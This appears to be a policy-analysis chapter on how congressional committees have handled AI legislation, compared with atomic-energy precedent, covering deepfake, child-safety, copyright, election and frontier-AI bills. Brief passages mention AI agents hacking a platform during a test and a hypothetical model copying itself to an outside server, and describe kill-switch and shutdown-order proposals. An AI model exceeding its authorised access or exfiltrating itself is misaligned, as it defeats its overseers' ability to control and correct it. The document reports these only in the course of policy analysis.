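### One committee for atomic energy

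Congress had already tried putting one strong committee in charge of a dangerous technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the new Atomic Energy Commission control of weapons and reactors, and created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee the commission. The committee had nine senators and nine representatives. Unlike other joint committees, it could report bills, and it often sent the same text to both chambers. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed," so committee members knew secrets that most of their colleagues in Congress did not.

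For most of the next three decades, the joint committee dominated nuclear policy. Its members pressed for the hydrogen bomb and nuclear submarines, and in 1954 they wrote the law that opened nuclear power to private companies. Critics complained that the committee promoted the industry it was supposed to oversee. The commission had the same conflict, since it both encouraged nuclear power and licensed reactors.

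The committee did sometimes press for safety. In 1956 its chair, Clinton Anderson, publicized the doubts that the commission's safety advisers had about a reactor near Detroit. The next year Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which required the advisers to publish their reports on reactor licenses and limited what nuclear companies would have to pay after an accident.

Other committees eventually imposed limits that the joint committee had not. *Calvert Cliffs* was a case against the Atomic Energy Commission, brought under an environmental act that came from the Interior, Public Works, and Merchant Marine and Fisheries committees. In 1974 Congress split the commission and gave responsibility for safety to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In 1977 it abolished the joint committee and divided its jurisdiction, including the authority over nuclear safety that Udall defended in 1980,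 among standing committees.

This history supports the environmental groups' fear that an industry can capture a single committee, but the committee's structure was not the only reason it promoted nuclear power. The 1954 law made the growth of nuclear power a national goal, and during the Cold War most members of Congress wanted the country to lead in atomic technology. Several committees sharing jurisdiction might have promoted nuclear power just as eagerly.

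### How much the reforms changed

Transportation and energy both support King's view that the reforms of 1974 and 1980 mostly formalized changes that had already happened. The Commerce Committee formally lost jurisdiction over aviation and most other transportation in 1974, but transportation had already fallen from about a quarter of the committee's hearing pages in the late 1940s to less than 5 percent.

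After the committee created Dingell's subcommittee in 1975, Dingell held hearings on synthetic fuels, solar power and a national energy strategy. In the year before the 1980 vote, more than 18 percent of the committee's hearing activity concerned energy subjects that the House then added to its rules.

The strongest counterexample is the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress abolished in 1977 despite its three decades of precedents and its basis in law. The committee's influence had already declined, but its abolition still transferred real authority to other committees.

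King's account also provides little information about reforms that failed. The House rejected Bolling's plan by 38 votes and Patterson's by a much larger margin, and either plan would have moved jurisdiction that committees were actively using. Modest reforms may have passed because chairs could defeat ambitious ones, but an ambitious reform might still have made a difference if it had passed.

Some reforms changed procedure instead of jurisdiction. The 1974 rules allowed a bill to be referred to more than one committee and let O'Neill propose his temporary committee. House Democrats separately weakened their committee chairs. In 1973 they guaranteed subcommittees their own budgets and authority, and in 1975 the full Democratic caucus voted to remove three chairs. These changes helped subcommittee chairs such as Dingell and Udall act independently, and probably contributed to the large number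 of panels claiming energy. King is persuasive about the lists of subjects in the House rules, but less so about the rules that determine who controls a bill.

### Lessons for a new technology

The lesson that most clearly applies to AI is that committee chairs resist losing jurisdiction. A new committee that took AI from Commerce, Judiciary and Science would give their chairs the same reason to unite that Dingell and Udall had. Their resistance will probably grow as each committee handles more AI bills. Congress created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy within a year or so of the first atomic bombs, before other committees had much of a claim to the subject.

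The pollution laws suggest that Congress can manage without a single committee when it can solve a problem one part at a time. Rules for children's chatbots, for example, do not depend much on export controls for chips. But frontier AI may be more like energy, because a strict testing requirement could affect military projects, competition with China and state laws. Members who care about any of these will want a say in it.

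O'Neill's success depended more on the political conditions of 1977. Democrats held 292 House seats, and the energy plan came from a president of their own party. But O'Neill had to leave the drafting to the standing committees, and three years later their chairs defeated a proposal for an energy committee that House leaders supported.

Party leaders have since gained power over chairs. In 2002 they sent the bill to create the Department of Homeland Security to 12 committees, then had a select committee of nine party leaders write the final House version. According to the Congressional Research Service, the nine ignored many of the standing committees' proposed changes. The House passed the bill 32 days after its introduction, and Congress finished work on it that November. The September 11 attacks made members unusually willing to act, but the case suggests that a Speaker who wanted an AI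 law could now overrule committee chairs more easily than O'Neill could.

A bargain like the one between Jackson and Muskie would be harder to strike today. Allott disliked their compromise, but he told the Senate that he had not tried to persuade other senators to oppose it and that he would support the water pollution bill even with the second office. The parties are now much further apart, so a senior Republican who objected to a Democratic AI bill would be more likely to organize a filibuster.

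## AI harms that fell to an existing committee: child safety, sexual deepfakes, copyright and elections

Congress passed the pollution laws of the 1970s largely one problem at a time, with one committee in each chamber taking the lead. Several AI problems resemble those cases because each is a new version of a problem a committee already handled. Sexual deepfakes and harm to children online fell mainly to the commerce committees, copyright to the judiciary committees, and federal elections to Senate Rules and House Administration. Committees held hearings on all of these problems and approved bills on most, but by autumn 2026 only one of the main bills, the TAKE IT DOWN Act on sexual deepfakes, had become law.

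### Sexual deepfakes

A sexual deepfake is a realistic, AI-generated sexual image or video of a real person, usually made without that person's consent. The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a federal crime to publish one, or to publish a genuine intimate image without consent. It also requires websites and apps to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. The FTC can treat a company's failure to do so as an unfair or deceptive business practice.

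The bill went to the commerce committees in both chambers, although a new federal crime would seem to belong with the judiciary committees. Its Senate sponsors, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, sat on both Commerce and Judiciary, so they could have voted on it in either committee. Senate Commerce received the bill on June 18, 2024, and approved it on July 31, according to LegiScan's *US SB4569*. The Senate passed it in December by unanimous consent, which requires that no senator object. House Energy and Commerce had received a House version in July but did not act on it, and both bills lapsed in January 2025.

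The second attempt went much faster. Cruz and Klobuchar reintroduced the bill on January 16, 2025, and the Senate passed it four weeks later without another committee vote. In the House, an Energy and Commerce subcommittee heard from child protection groups and a former FTC commissioner on March 26. The full committee approved the bill 49 to 1 on April 8, according to its *House Report 119-82* (2025). The House then passed the Senate's text 409 to 2, and President Trump signed it on May 19, eleven months after the bill was first introduced. Melania Trump had campaigned for the bill, and several large technology companies supported it.

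The drafting probably explains why Judiciary was not involved. The criminal part of the act amends section 223 of the Communications Act of 1934, a statute that the commerce committees oversee. That section already punished obscene and harassing phone calls with up to two years in prison. In 1996, a telecommunications law from the commerce committees extended it to indecent material on the internet, though the Supreme Court struck down most of that extension a year later. The committees therefore had a precedent for writing crimes into this statute.

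The SHIELD Act, which Klobuchar sponsored with John Cornyn, would have punished much the same conduct as TAKE IT DOWN, but by amending the federal criminal code, and it went to Senate Judiciary. TAKE IT DOWN also gave the FTC a role, which would have brought it to Commerce anyway. Because the Senate normally sends a whole bill to one committee, either the FTC's role or the placement of the criminal provisions outside the criminal code could explain the referral.

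The House provides better evidence because its bill could have gone to Judiciary as an additional committee, but it went only to Energy and Commerce. That committee's report contains no exchange of letters with Judiciary, which one would expect if Judiciary had claimed the criminal provisions and then agreed not to consider them. The report does not explain the referral, but the parliamentarian most likely regarded a crime in the Communications Act as Energy and Commerce's business. If the sponsors had put the same crime in the criminal code, Judiciary would almost certainly have received the bill too.

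Judiciary has its own bill on sexual deepfakes. The DEFIANCE Act would let victims sue the people who make or share them, with damages of $150,000 or more. It builds on a 2022 provision that let victims sue over genuine images. Congress enacted that provision as part of the Violence Against Women Act, which the judiciary committees handle. The provision appears in the U.S. Code's title on commerce and trade, but the commerce committees did not get the bill. A statute's history in Congress seems to matter more than its place in the code when bills are assigned to committees.

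The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act by unanimous consent in July 2024. It did so again in January 2026, after users of the chatbot Grok had produced large numbers of sexual images of real people. The House did not pass the bill either time. In June 2026 the leaders of Senate Judiciary, Chuck Grassley and Dick Durbin, tried to attach it to the annual defense bill, according to Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026).

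The two committees' bills do not conflict, since a victim could ask a website to remove an image, report its maker to prosecutors and also sue. Commerce and Judiciary were therefore not blocking each other the way they had over databases in 1999. The outcomes diverged in the House, where Energy and Commerce advanced TAKE IT DOWN within weeks and Republican leaders wanted a vote on it.

### Child safety on social media

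The commerce committees' claim to children's online safety dates mainly from the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, which limits the data websites can collect from children under 13. The FTC enforces that law, so later bills that give the FTC similar duties tend to go to the same committees.

The best known of these is the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn first introduced in February 2022. It would give online platforms a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent certain harms to minors, including depression, anxiety and eating disorders. The duty would cover design features such as endless scrolling and automated recommendations.

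Senate Commerce has approved KOSA three times, in 2022, 2023 and 2026. After the 2023 vote, Axios (2023) reported that several members still wanted changes, partly because LGBTQ groups feared the bill would harm online communities that young people relied on. Its sponsors revised it, and in July 2024 the Senate passed it 91 to 3. House Energy and Commerce approved a weaker version that September, but House leaders never scheduled a vote, and the bill lapsed.

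In the next Congress, Energy and Commerce began again with hearings. One subcommittee examined AI chatbots on November 18, 2025, and another took testimony on 19 draft child safety bills on December 2 (Children and Screens, 2026). The committee combined 12 bills into the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act. After talks between the parties broke down, it approved the package 28 to 24 on March 5, 2026, with every Democrat opposed (Axios, *House GOP advances kids' online safety package*).

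The committee's chair, Brett Guthrie, then negotiated with its senior Democrat, Frank Pallone. Their compromise added privacy protections for minors and let states keep or pass stricter laws. On June 29 the House passed the bill 267 to 117, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). Guthrie used suspension of the rules, so the bill needed two-thirds of the votes cast, or 256 of 384. Republicans alone could not supply that many, which gave Pallone considerable bargaining power.

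The House's KIDS Act would require platforms to have "reasonable policies" on harms such as threats of violence, sexual exploitation and the sale of drugs, but it has no duty of care. If a 14-year-old developed an eating disorder after a video app recommended hundreds of dieting videos to her, the FTC could ask under KOSA whether the company had taken reasonable care in designing its recommendations. The company would have a much easier defense under the KIDS Act, because eating disorders are not among the harms that Roll Call lists for the bill.

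Blackburn, Blumenthal and Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Senate Commerce, opposed the House bill. Senate Commerce approved KOSA again on August 5, by voice vote. Shortly before the October recess, Blumenthal asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, but Rand Paul objected. By then members of each chamber were calling the duty of care a red line, according to Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026).

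House Energy and Commerce and Senate Commerce disagree over how much responsibility a platform should have for its design. Competition for jurisdiction does not explain this dispute well, because the two committees are counterparts and neither can take the other's subjects. Free speech groups also oppose both bills, and their objections would apply whichever committee had written the bills. David Inserra of the Cato Institute, for example, called the Senate bill a "dangerous assault on free speech" (quoted in Liu 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*).

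### Chatbots and AI companions

Two Senate committees do have competing claims over chatbots. The danger to children became prominent after parents blamed AI companions, chatbots that imitate a friend or romantic partner, for their children's deaths. One parent, Megan Garcia, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in September 2025 that chatbots had manipulated and "sexually groomed" her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, in the months before his suicide, according to K-12 Dive.

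Josh Hawley, who chaired that subcommittee, introduced the GUARD Act the following month. The bill's criminal penalties gave Judiciary a strong claim to it, and the committee approved it unanimously on April 30, 2026. Garcia's son was among the cases Hawley cited. Three months later, Senate Commerce approved Cruz's CHATBOT Act, which relies on parents instead of a ban.

| | GUARD Act | CHATBOT Act |
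| --- | --- | --- |
| Committee vote | Judiciary, 22 to 0 | Commerce, voice vote |
| Access for minors | No AI companions for anyone under 18 | Accounts with a parent's consent |
| How it works | Chatbots verify every user's age | Parents oversee use through a family account |
| Self-harm | Criminal penalties if a chatbot solicits a minor to self-harm | Companies make reasonable efforts to prevent it and refer suicidal minors to crisis services |

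Each committee chose a remedy close to its usual work. Judiciary wrote criminal offenses, and Commerce wrote rules for a consumer product. The bills also differ on whether a parent could let a 16-year-old use an AI companion. The GUARD Act would forbid it, while the CHATBOT Act would leave more of the decision to the parent. A company offering an ordinary chatbot that helps with homework could comply with both bills, but it would have to check ages as well as obtain consent.

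Combining them looks easier than combining the database bills of 1999 would have been, because overlapping membership should help the two committees bargain. Cruz sits on both Commerce and Judiciary, and he joined Judiciary's unanimous vote for Hawley's bill. Adam Schiff, another member of Judiciary, helped introduce the CHATBOT Act. Still, the overlap did not stop the committees from producing separate bills.

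The Senate Commerce Committee approved two other AI bills on August 5, according to its *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. Ed Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act would ban advertising to minors in chatbots and limit how long a chatbot can remember their conversations. Tammy Duckworth's bill on AI toys would mostly commission a study and ask two agencies for recommendations. Cruz and Cantwell argued over Markey's bill at the markup because Cruz wanted to let parents extend the memory limit for uses such as language learning.

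The House's KIDS Act would also require parental controls for chatbots. By the autumn, Congress had at least four sets of proposed rules for children's chatbots, and committees had approved all of them. IAPP's *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate* reported that the GUARD Act was ready for the full Senate after Judiciary's vote, but this only means that the majority leader can schedule it.

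The White House and Blackburn had meanwhile been discussing a deal in which Congress would override some state AI laws and the White House would support KOSA. Axios reported in June that the talks were going badly and that Grassley and Durbin's separate plan for the defense bill might complicate them further. That report is the clearest sign that Judiciary's competition with Commerce made a child safety law harder to pass. But Axios also described larger obstacles, including differences between the House and Senate, divisions within the White House and child safety groups' reluctance to give up state laws.

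### Copyright and likeness

Copyright is the AI problem most clearly assigned to a single committee in each chamber. House and Senate rules both list it under the Judiciary Committee's jurisdiction, and the Future of Life Institute notes that House Judiciary has a subcommittee on "Courts, Intellectual Property, Artificial Intelligence, and the Internet." But through the end of 2025, neither Judiciary committee had voted on any of the main bills about AI and creative work.

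One question Congress has faced is whether people should control AI imitations of their own voices and faces. In April 2023 an anonymous producer released "Heart on My Sleeve," a song with AI vocals that sounded like Drake and The Weeknd. Copyright protects a recording or a composition but not a person's voice, and state laws on the use of a person's likeness vary widely.

The NO FAKES Act would create a federal right over realistic digital copies of a person's voice or appearance. People could sue anyone who made or distributed an unauthorized copy, and in some cases an online service that failed to remove one after a complaint. Chris Coons and Blackburn introduced the bill with two colleagues in July 2024 and again in April 2025. Because the right would be close to a new form of intellectual property, the bill went to Judiciary, where subcommittees held hearings on the subject in April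 2024 and May 2025.

Record companies, the actors' union and some technology companies, including OpenAI and YouTube, support the NO FAKES Act. Civil liberties groups worry that websites would remove parody and criticism to avoid lawsuits. Supporters also have to decide how far the bill should override state laws, such as Tennessee's 2024 law protecting musicians' voices. In June 2026 the bill was part of the deal that Blackburn was discussing with the White House.

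The other question is whether AI companies may train models on copyrighted work without permission. Some members have proposed disclosure as a first step, since an author can hardly sue over copying that nobody can prove:

- **Advance notice.** A 2024 House bill by Schiff, then a representative, would have required developers to tell the Copyright Office which copyrighted works they had used, at least 30 days before releasing a model.
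- **Subpoenas.** Peter Welch's TRAIN Act would let copyright owners obtain a developer's training records if they believed in good faith that the developer had used their work.

Judiciary did not have complete control over copyright issues, even though the rules explicitly assign copyright to it. In July 2024 Cantwell, then chair of Senate Commerce, introduced the COPIED Act. It would direct NIST to develop standards for labeling the origin of digital content and prohibit companies from training AI on labeled work without the owner's consent. The FTC and state attorneys general would enforce it. The bill offered artists some of what they wanted from copyright law without amending that law, and it went to Cantwell's own committee. Blackburn cosponsored it three weeks before introducing the NO FAKES Act, which went to Judiciary.

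Meanwhile, courts were deciding whether AI training counts as fair use, the exception that allows some copying without permission. In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled for AI companies in lawsuits by authors. William Alsup found that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors presented too little evidence of harm to their sales, but wrote that such training would often be illegal. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over pirated books.

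These cases gave members a reason to wait. A vote on training data would anger either the AI companies or publishers and film studios, and a court might settle the question first. Each side could also hope to win more from a judge than from a compromise in Judiciary. In May 2025 the Copyright Office advised the government to let the licensing market develop before intervening, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to leave the fair use question to the courts.

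However, the NO FAKES Act more likely stalled because of disagreement about free speech, website liability and state law. The court cases do not explain this, because none of them was about to create a national right over a person's voice.

### Elections

Senate Rules and House Administration have explicit authority over federal elections and handle the Federal Election Campaign Act, the main law on campaign money and advertising. Senate Rules held a hearing on AI and elections in September 2023, when Klobuchar was its chair. Four months later, New Hampshire voters received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary.

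On May 15, 2024, the committee approved three bills that Klobuchar had introduced with Republican cosponsors:

- **Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act (9 to 2).** It would ban materially deceptive AI images, video and audio of federal candidates, with exceptions for satire and news.
- **AI Transparency in Elections Act (9 to 2).** It would require a disclaimer on political advertisements made substantially with AI.
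- **Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act (11 to 0).** It would have the Election Assistance Commission write voluntary guidelines for the officials who run elections.

Klobuchar asked the Senate on July 31 to pass the first two bills by unanimous consent. Deb Fischer, the senior Republican on the Rules Committee, objected because she thought they would restrict political speech and preferred to leave the subject to the states. Schumer could have used several days of floor time to try to overcome the objection, but he did not. All three bills lapsed in January 2025, including the one on voluntary guidelines, which nobody on the committee had opposed.

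Their prospects then worsened because the committee's new chair, Mitch McConnell, had very different views, though its jurisdiction had not changed. McConnell has fought limits on campaign spending for decades and was the lead plaintiff in a Supreme Court case against the campaign finance law of 2002. Klobuchar reintroduced the ban on deceptive material in March 2025, but he was unlikely to be interested in a bill that restricts political advertising. Alex Padilla, the Democrat most likely to replace McConnell as chair in January 2027, may be more willing to take it up.

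Federal agencies applied existing law to part of the problem. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) confirmed that a 1991 law on automated calls applied to AI-generated voices, and it later fined the consultant behind the New Hampshire calls $6 million. That September, the Federal Election Commission decided against new rules on AI and said that the existing ban on fraudulently impersonating candidates applied to any technology.

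The agencies also disputed jurisdiction. When the FCC proposed requiring broadcasters to disclose AI in political advertisements, the chair of the Federal Election Commission complained that the FCC was intruding on his agency's authority. The FCC never finished the rule.

States did much more. By the end of 2025, 28 of them had laws on deepfakes in political campaigns. Most of these laws require a label or ban deceptive material shortly before an election. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws, one because it conflicted with a federal statute that protects online platforms and the other because it violated the First Amendment. The First Amendment ruling suggests that Fischer's concern about speech had some legal basis and that a federal ban might have met the same objection in court.

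A federal law may also have seemed less necessary because states had acted and because no deepfake clearly changed the result of a major race in the 2024 election.

### Where the bills stopped

Apart from the copyright bills, most of these proposals got out of committee but stalled later. Fischer blocked the election bills on the Senate floor, House leaders did not take up KOSA in 2024, and in 2026 the two chambers could not agree on the duty of care.

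The Senate can overcome a single senator's objection with enough votes and floor time. KOSA had 75 cosponsors in August 2026, well over the 60 votes needed to end debate, so the majority leader could have passed it over Paul's objection by giving it several days on the floor. Using that time was less worthwhile because the House would still have had to accept the bill's duty of care.

TAKE IT DOWN avoided these problems because no senator objected and both chambers passed the same text. It is the only bill in the table below, which runs to autumn 2026, to have become law.

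| Harm | Committee home | Furthest a bill got | Enacted federal law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sexual deepfakes (crimes and removal) | Commerce committees | Both committees approved the TAKE IT DOWN Act | TAKE IT DOWN Act, May 2025 |
| Sexual deepfakes (lawsuits by victims) | Judiciary committees | The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act in 2024 and 2026 | None |
| Harm to children on social media | Commerce committees | The Senate passed KOSA in 2024; the House passed the KIDS Act in 2026 | None |
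| Harm to children from chatbots | Commerce committees and Senate Judiciary | Senate committees approved the GUARD and CHATBOT Acts; the House passed the KIDS Act | None |
| Imitation of voices and faces | Judiciary committees | Subcommittee hearings on the NO FAKES Act | None |
| AI training on copyrighted work | Judiciary committees | Hearings on the subject | None |
| Deceptive AI in elections | Senate Rules and House Administration | Senate Rules approved three bills in 2024 | None |

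## Catastrophic and loss-of-control risks: several claimants and no lead committee

Chatbots that harm children fall within the ordinary work of a few committees, but the most extreme risks from frontier AI don't fit any committee's work as neatly. By December 2026, members of Congress had written at least eight proposals to address these risks, which together relied on three federal departments. Congress had enacted none of them. Frontier AI also had no lead committee, one that the others accept as the main author of legislation on a subject.

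The committee system could have caused this in three ways. No committee may have considered the risk its responsibility. Several may have claimed it and blocked each other, as Judiciary and Commerce may have done over databases in 1999. Or a single committee may have controlled the main bill and had a chair who did not want to advance it.

Neglect, mutual blocking and a reluctant chair would each leave different evidence. If committees neglect a risk, bills on it tend to come from members who don't sit on the committees that receive them, and those committees take no action. If committees block each other, they should produce competing texts, or one should be holding a bill that another has reported. If a chair is reluctant, the bill stays in its primary committee without a markup.

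### The AI Safety Institute bills of 2024

In November 2023 the Biden administration announced an AI Safety Institute inside NIST to test advanced models with their developers' cooperation. No statute protected the institute, so a later president could close it, and members of both chambers tried to write it into law.

Cantwell, who then chaired Senate Commerce, introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act in April 2024 with Todd Young, a Republican. Her committee approved it on July 31, the same day it approved the TAKE IT DOWN Act. In the House, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, sponsored a similar bill, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, which the Science Committee approved in September. Both bills would have kept testing voluntary, which probably helped them get through committees that already oversaw NIST.

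Neither chamber voted on its bill, although more than 60 companies, universities and advocacy groups asked Congress that October to pass one before the end of the year. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, told Fox News in 2024 that there was "no consensus" for a large AI framework, and worried that heavy regulation would let China catch up. His comment only partly explains why the institute bills failed, since they were much smaller than a framework, but it suggests that House leaders were not looking for AI bills to bring to the floor.

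One committee in each chamber claimed the bill and approved it within months, but party leaders did not schedule a vote, so none of the three committee explanations fits this episode. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In 2026 Young and Cantwell proposed writing the center into law.

In December 2024, Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced a stronger bill. It would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review frontier models before release and check whether they could help someone build biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or mount a cyberattack. In April the group had listed four options for who could do this oversight: the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a new agency or a council of existing ones. But Romney was retiring and that Congress had only two weeks left, so the bill had no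 realistic chance of passing.

### An Energy Department program from two Judiciary senators

In 2023, when they led a Judiciary subcommittee, Hawley and Blumenthal proposed licensing advanced AI. In September 2025 they introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would instead have the Energy Department test advanced models for dangers including loss of control. Developers could not release a model without taking part in the testing, and those that broke the rules would owe at least $1 million a day.

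The Energy Department is a sensible choice on technical grounds, because its laboratories employ people who know how to handle nuclear secrets and run very large computers. It was a less obvious choice for two senators who wanted to keep control of their bill, because Judiciary does not oversee the department and neither senator sat on Energy and Natural Resources or on Commerce, the two committees with the best claim to the bill. The bill probably went to Commerce, because most of its text regulates companies that sell AI models.

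Sponsors without a seat on the committee that receives their bill can't vote on it there or press the chair at meetings. A year after introducing their bill, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to ask for a vote (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Their letter cited "rogue AI agent swarms" that had broken into public websites, a reference to events such as the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. The two senators used the attack to argue for testing frontier models in general, though members could have treated it as an ordinary computer security problem.

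A House bill by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require powerful models to have a "kill switch" and let a third department, Homeland Security, order a shutdown, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). This role would give the House Homeland Security Committee a claim to the bill. Energy and Commerce could also claim it, since the switch is a requirement on a commercial product.

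### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

The most important House effort came from Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. On June 4, 2026, they and four colleagues released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. Members publish a discussion draft for comment without introducing it, so it is not referred to a committee.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft that would require developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risk. The draft defines this as a foreseeable risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. These developers would face penalties of up to $1 million a day. In exchange, Congress would override state laws on AI model development for three years.

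The draft also covered many subjects besides catastrophic risk. It would have renewed a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats, which would interest the homeland security committees. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it would also have required companies to disclose AI-related mass layoffs and ordered a study of content moderation. The House can easily end up referring a bill that broad to many committees. When Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced a broad AI bill in September 2025, the House sent it to the Science Committee and 11 others, according to congress.wiki (2025).

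Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced a much narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. *What They're Saying*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, calls it an updated version of the draft's "Commerce-focused portions." The bill gives nearly all its new powers to the Commerce Department, so "Commerce" could mean the department, the commerce committees or both. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that on July 23 the House sent the bill to Energy and Commerce, with an additional referral to Science. All six sponsors sat on at least one of those committees, and Obernolte sat on both.

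The bill sorts developers by size. The thresholds below come from Daniel Parshall's close reading in *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026). Parshall directs the Canary Institute for AI Policy and was advising the sponsors on corrections.

| Developer | Threshold | Duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier | Trains a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish transparency reports; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
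| Large frontier | Also has $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years | The same, plus a public safety framework, a yearly independent audit and registration |
| Very large frontier | The same tests at $5 billion and $10 billion | The same, plus continuing assessment by a licensed outside body |

Parshall estimates that the top tier covers about five companies.

The FRONTIER Act treats loss of control and catastrophic risk differently. If a model copied itself to an outside server and did no damage, its developer would still have to report the incident, because loss of control counts as a serious incident even when nobody is hurt. But the Secretary of Commerce could order the developer to stop using the model only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Such an order could last 45 days at first and 90 days once final, and a developer that defied it could owe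 $10 million a day.

According to Parshall, these orders would be the only way for any part of the federal government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of catastrophic risk. That would prevent the Defense and Homeland Security departments from using similar powers and weaken the claims of the committees that oversee them. It also conflicts directly with Lieu and Moran's bill. Trahan defended the choice of the Commerce Department at a September event, saying AI safety should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus."

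The narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, omits the June draft's protections for employees who report dangerous practices. It invites members of the public to report incidents confidentially, but an employee could still report a danger to the government and then lose her job for it. Parshall finds the omission odd. The sponsors may have wanted to avoid labor provisions that would have given the Education and Workforce Committee a claim to the bill, but this is a guess, and they may just have postponed the issue.

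The new version also overrode fewer state laws, which won over some critics. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI had argued that the June draft would do more harm than good because it displaced so much state law (Bullock 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*). After the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, he called it by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced anywhere, though he still thought passing it would be "a pretty heavy lift."

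### Did Energy and Commerce reject the bill?

The committee had not voted on the FRONTIER Act by mid-September. LegiScan's entries through early September show only the bill's introduction and referral. On September 16, Guthrie, the committee's chair, was still discussing a committee vote as a possibility.

Guthrie's comments show that his committee had not yet approved the FRONTIER Act, though a headline from the next day, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), could suggest otherwise. The line under it describes a measure that would require incident reports and outside audits, which fits the FRONTIER Act. Saxena reported that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor.

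Guthrie became less definite about timing over the summer. On July 1 he argued that Congress needed to produce an AI framework before the end of the year, and thought the bipartisan proposal could be a good starting point (Whitford, 2026, *US Rep. Guthrie says 'don't count out' AI regulatory framework this year*). By September he would not commit to a date and thought a vote might have to wait until 2027. "I'm not saying nothing will happen," he told Politico, in an interview reposted in *No AI regulation until next year* (Mark, 2026). He added that a bill of such magnitude needed work, and again called the proposal a starting point.

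Guthrie had left open a vote on some version of the bill, so some later accounts overstate his position. Faisal (2026), for example, wrote in *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* that the chair had said the bill would no longer advance. In practice the difference was small, because a delay into 2027 meant starting again with a new bill, possibly under a Democratic chair. There is no sign of a markup later in the autumn. The House was in recess until after the election, and in November Trahan and Obernolte published a revised outline instead of pushing the July text to a vote.

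The additional referral to Science did not cause the delay, because Energy and Commerce had to act first. Energy and Commerce was also not too busy or divided to handle AI, since Guthrie could move AI legislation when he and his party's leaders wanted it. On the same day as his interview, the House passed, with his support, a bill meant to make data center companies pay for their own electricity. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairman Guthrie Blasts Senate Democrats for Failing to Protect Americans* records that Senate Democrats blocked the bill two weeks later.

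Those leaders did not want frontier regulation before the election. Speaker Mike Johnson argued that AI companies could "self-regulate," and President Trump called the warnings about AI a hoax. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that Scalise had said in June that he would look to Guthrie and his committee for AI legislation rather than to Obernolte. Obernolte belonged to the same committee, so Scalise was in effect siding with its chair over one of its members, and no other committee was involved.

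It is therefore hard to say how much Guthrie's own preferences mattered. A chair who badly wanted the bill could at least have held a markup, which doesn't require the Speaker's permission. But he would have used his members' time on a bill that Johnson was unlikely to bring to the floor and Trump was unlikely to sign.

Guthrie may also have disliked how the bill treated state laws. In 2025 he had introduced the proposal to halt state AI regulation for years (The Markup, *Congress moves to cut off states' AI regulations*, 2025), and Scalise cared more about preemption than any other part of AI policy. When the sponsors narrowed preemption in July to satisfy safety groups, they made the bill less valuable to the Republicans who controlled whether it advanced.

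Democrats had their own reasons to hold back. A party commission on AI, led by Reps. Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer, rejected the June draft on the day it appeared because it "does not meet the enormity of the moment." An article on Lieu's office website said Democrats might wait until 2027, when a House majority would give them more leverage. Industry, civil society and labor groups also found reasons to oppose the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

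### Cruz, Cantwell and the majority leader's bill

The Senate had fewer jurisdictional problems than the House, because its Commerce Committee oversees both NIST and the FTC. In 2026 Cruz, the committee's chair, was working on a frontier AI bill with Majority Leader John Thune and Klobuchar. Thune and Klobuchar had steered an earlier AI bill through the same committee in July 2024. The new bill was still unpublished in September, but Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, considered it the most likely vehicle for action that year.

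Cantwell, by then the committee's senior Democrat, posted her concerns on social media on September 9. A week later she was not part of the negotiations, although she had given feedback earlier. She opposed a light-touch approach and overriding state laws with a weak federal standard. Cruz wanted a federal standard that dealt with the "patchwork" of state laws and gave a role to "independent judges" of AI safety. He told reporters that his committee was working hard on a possible markup, and that the question was whether the parties could agree.

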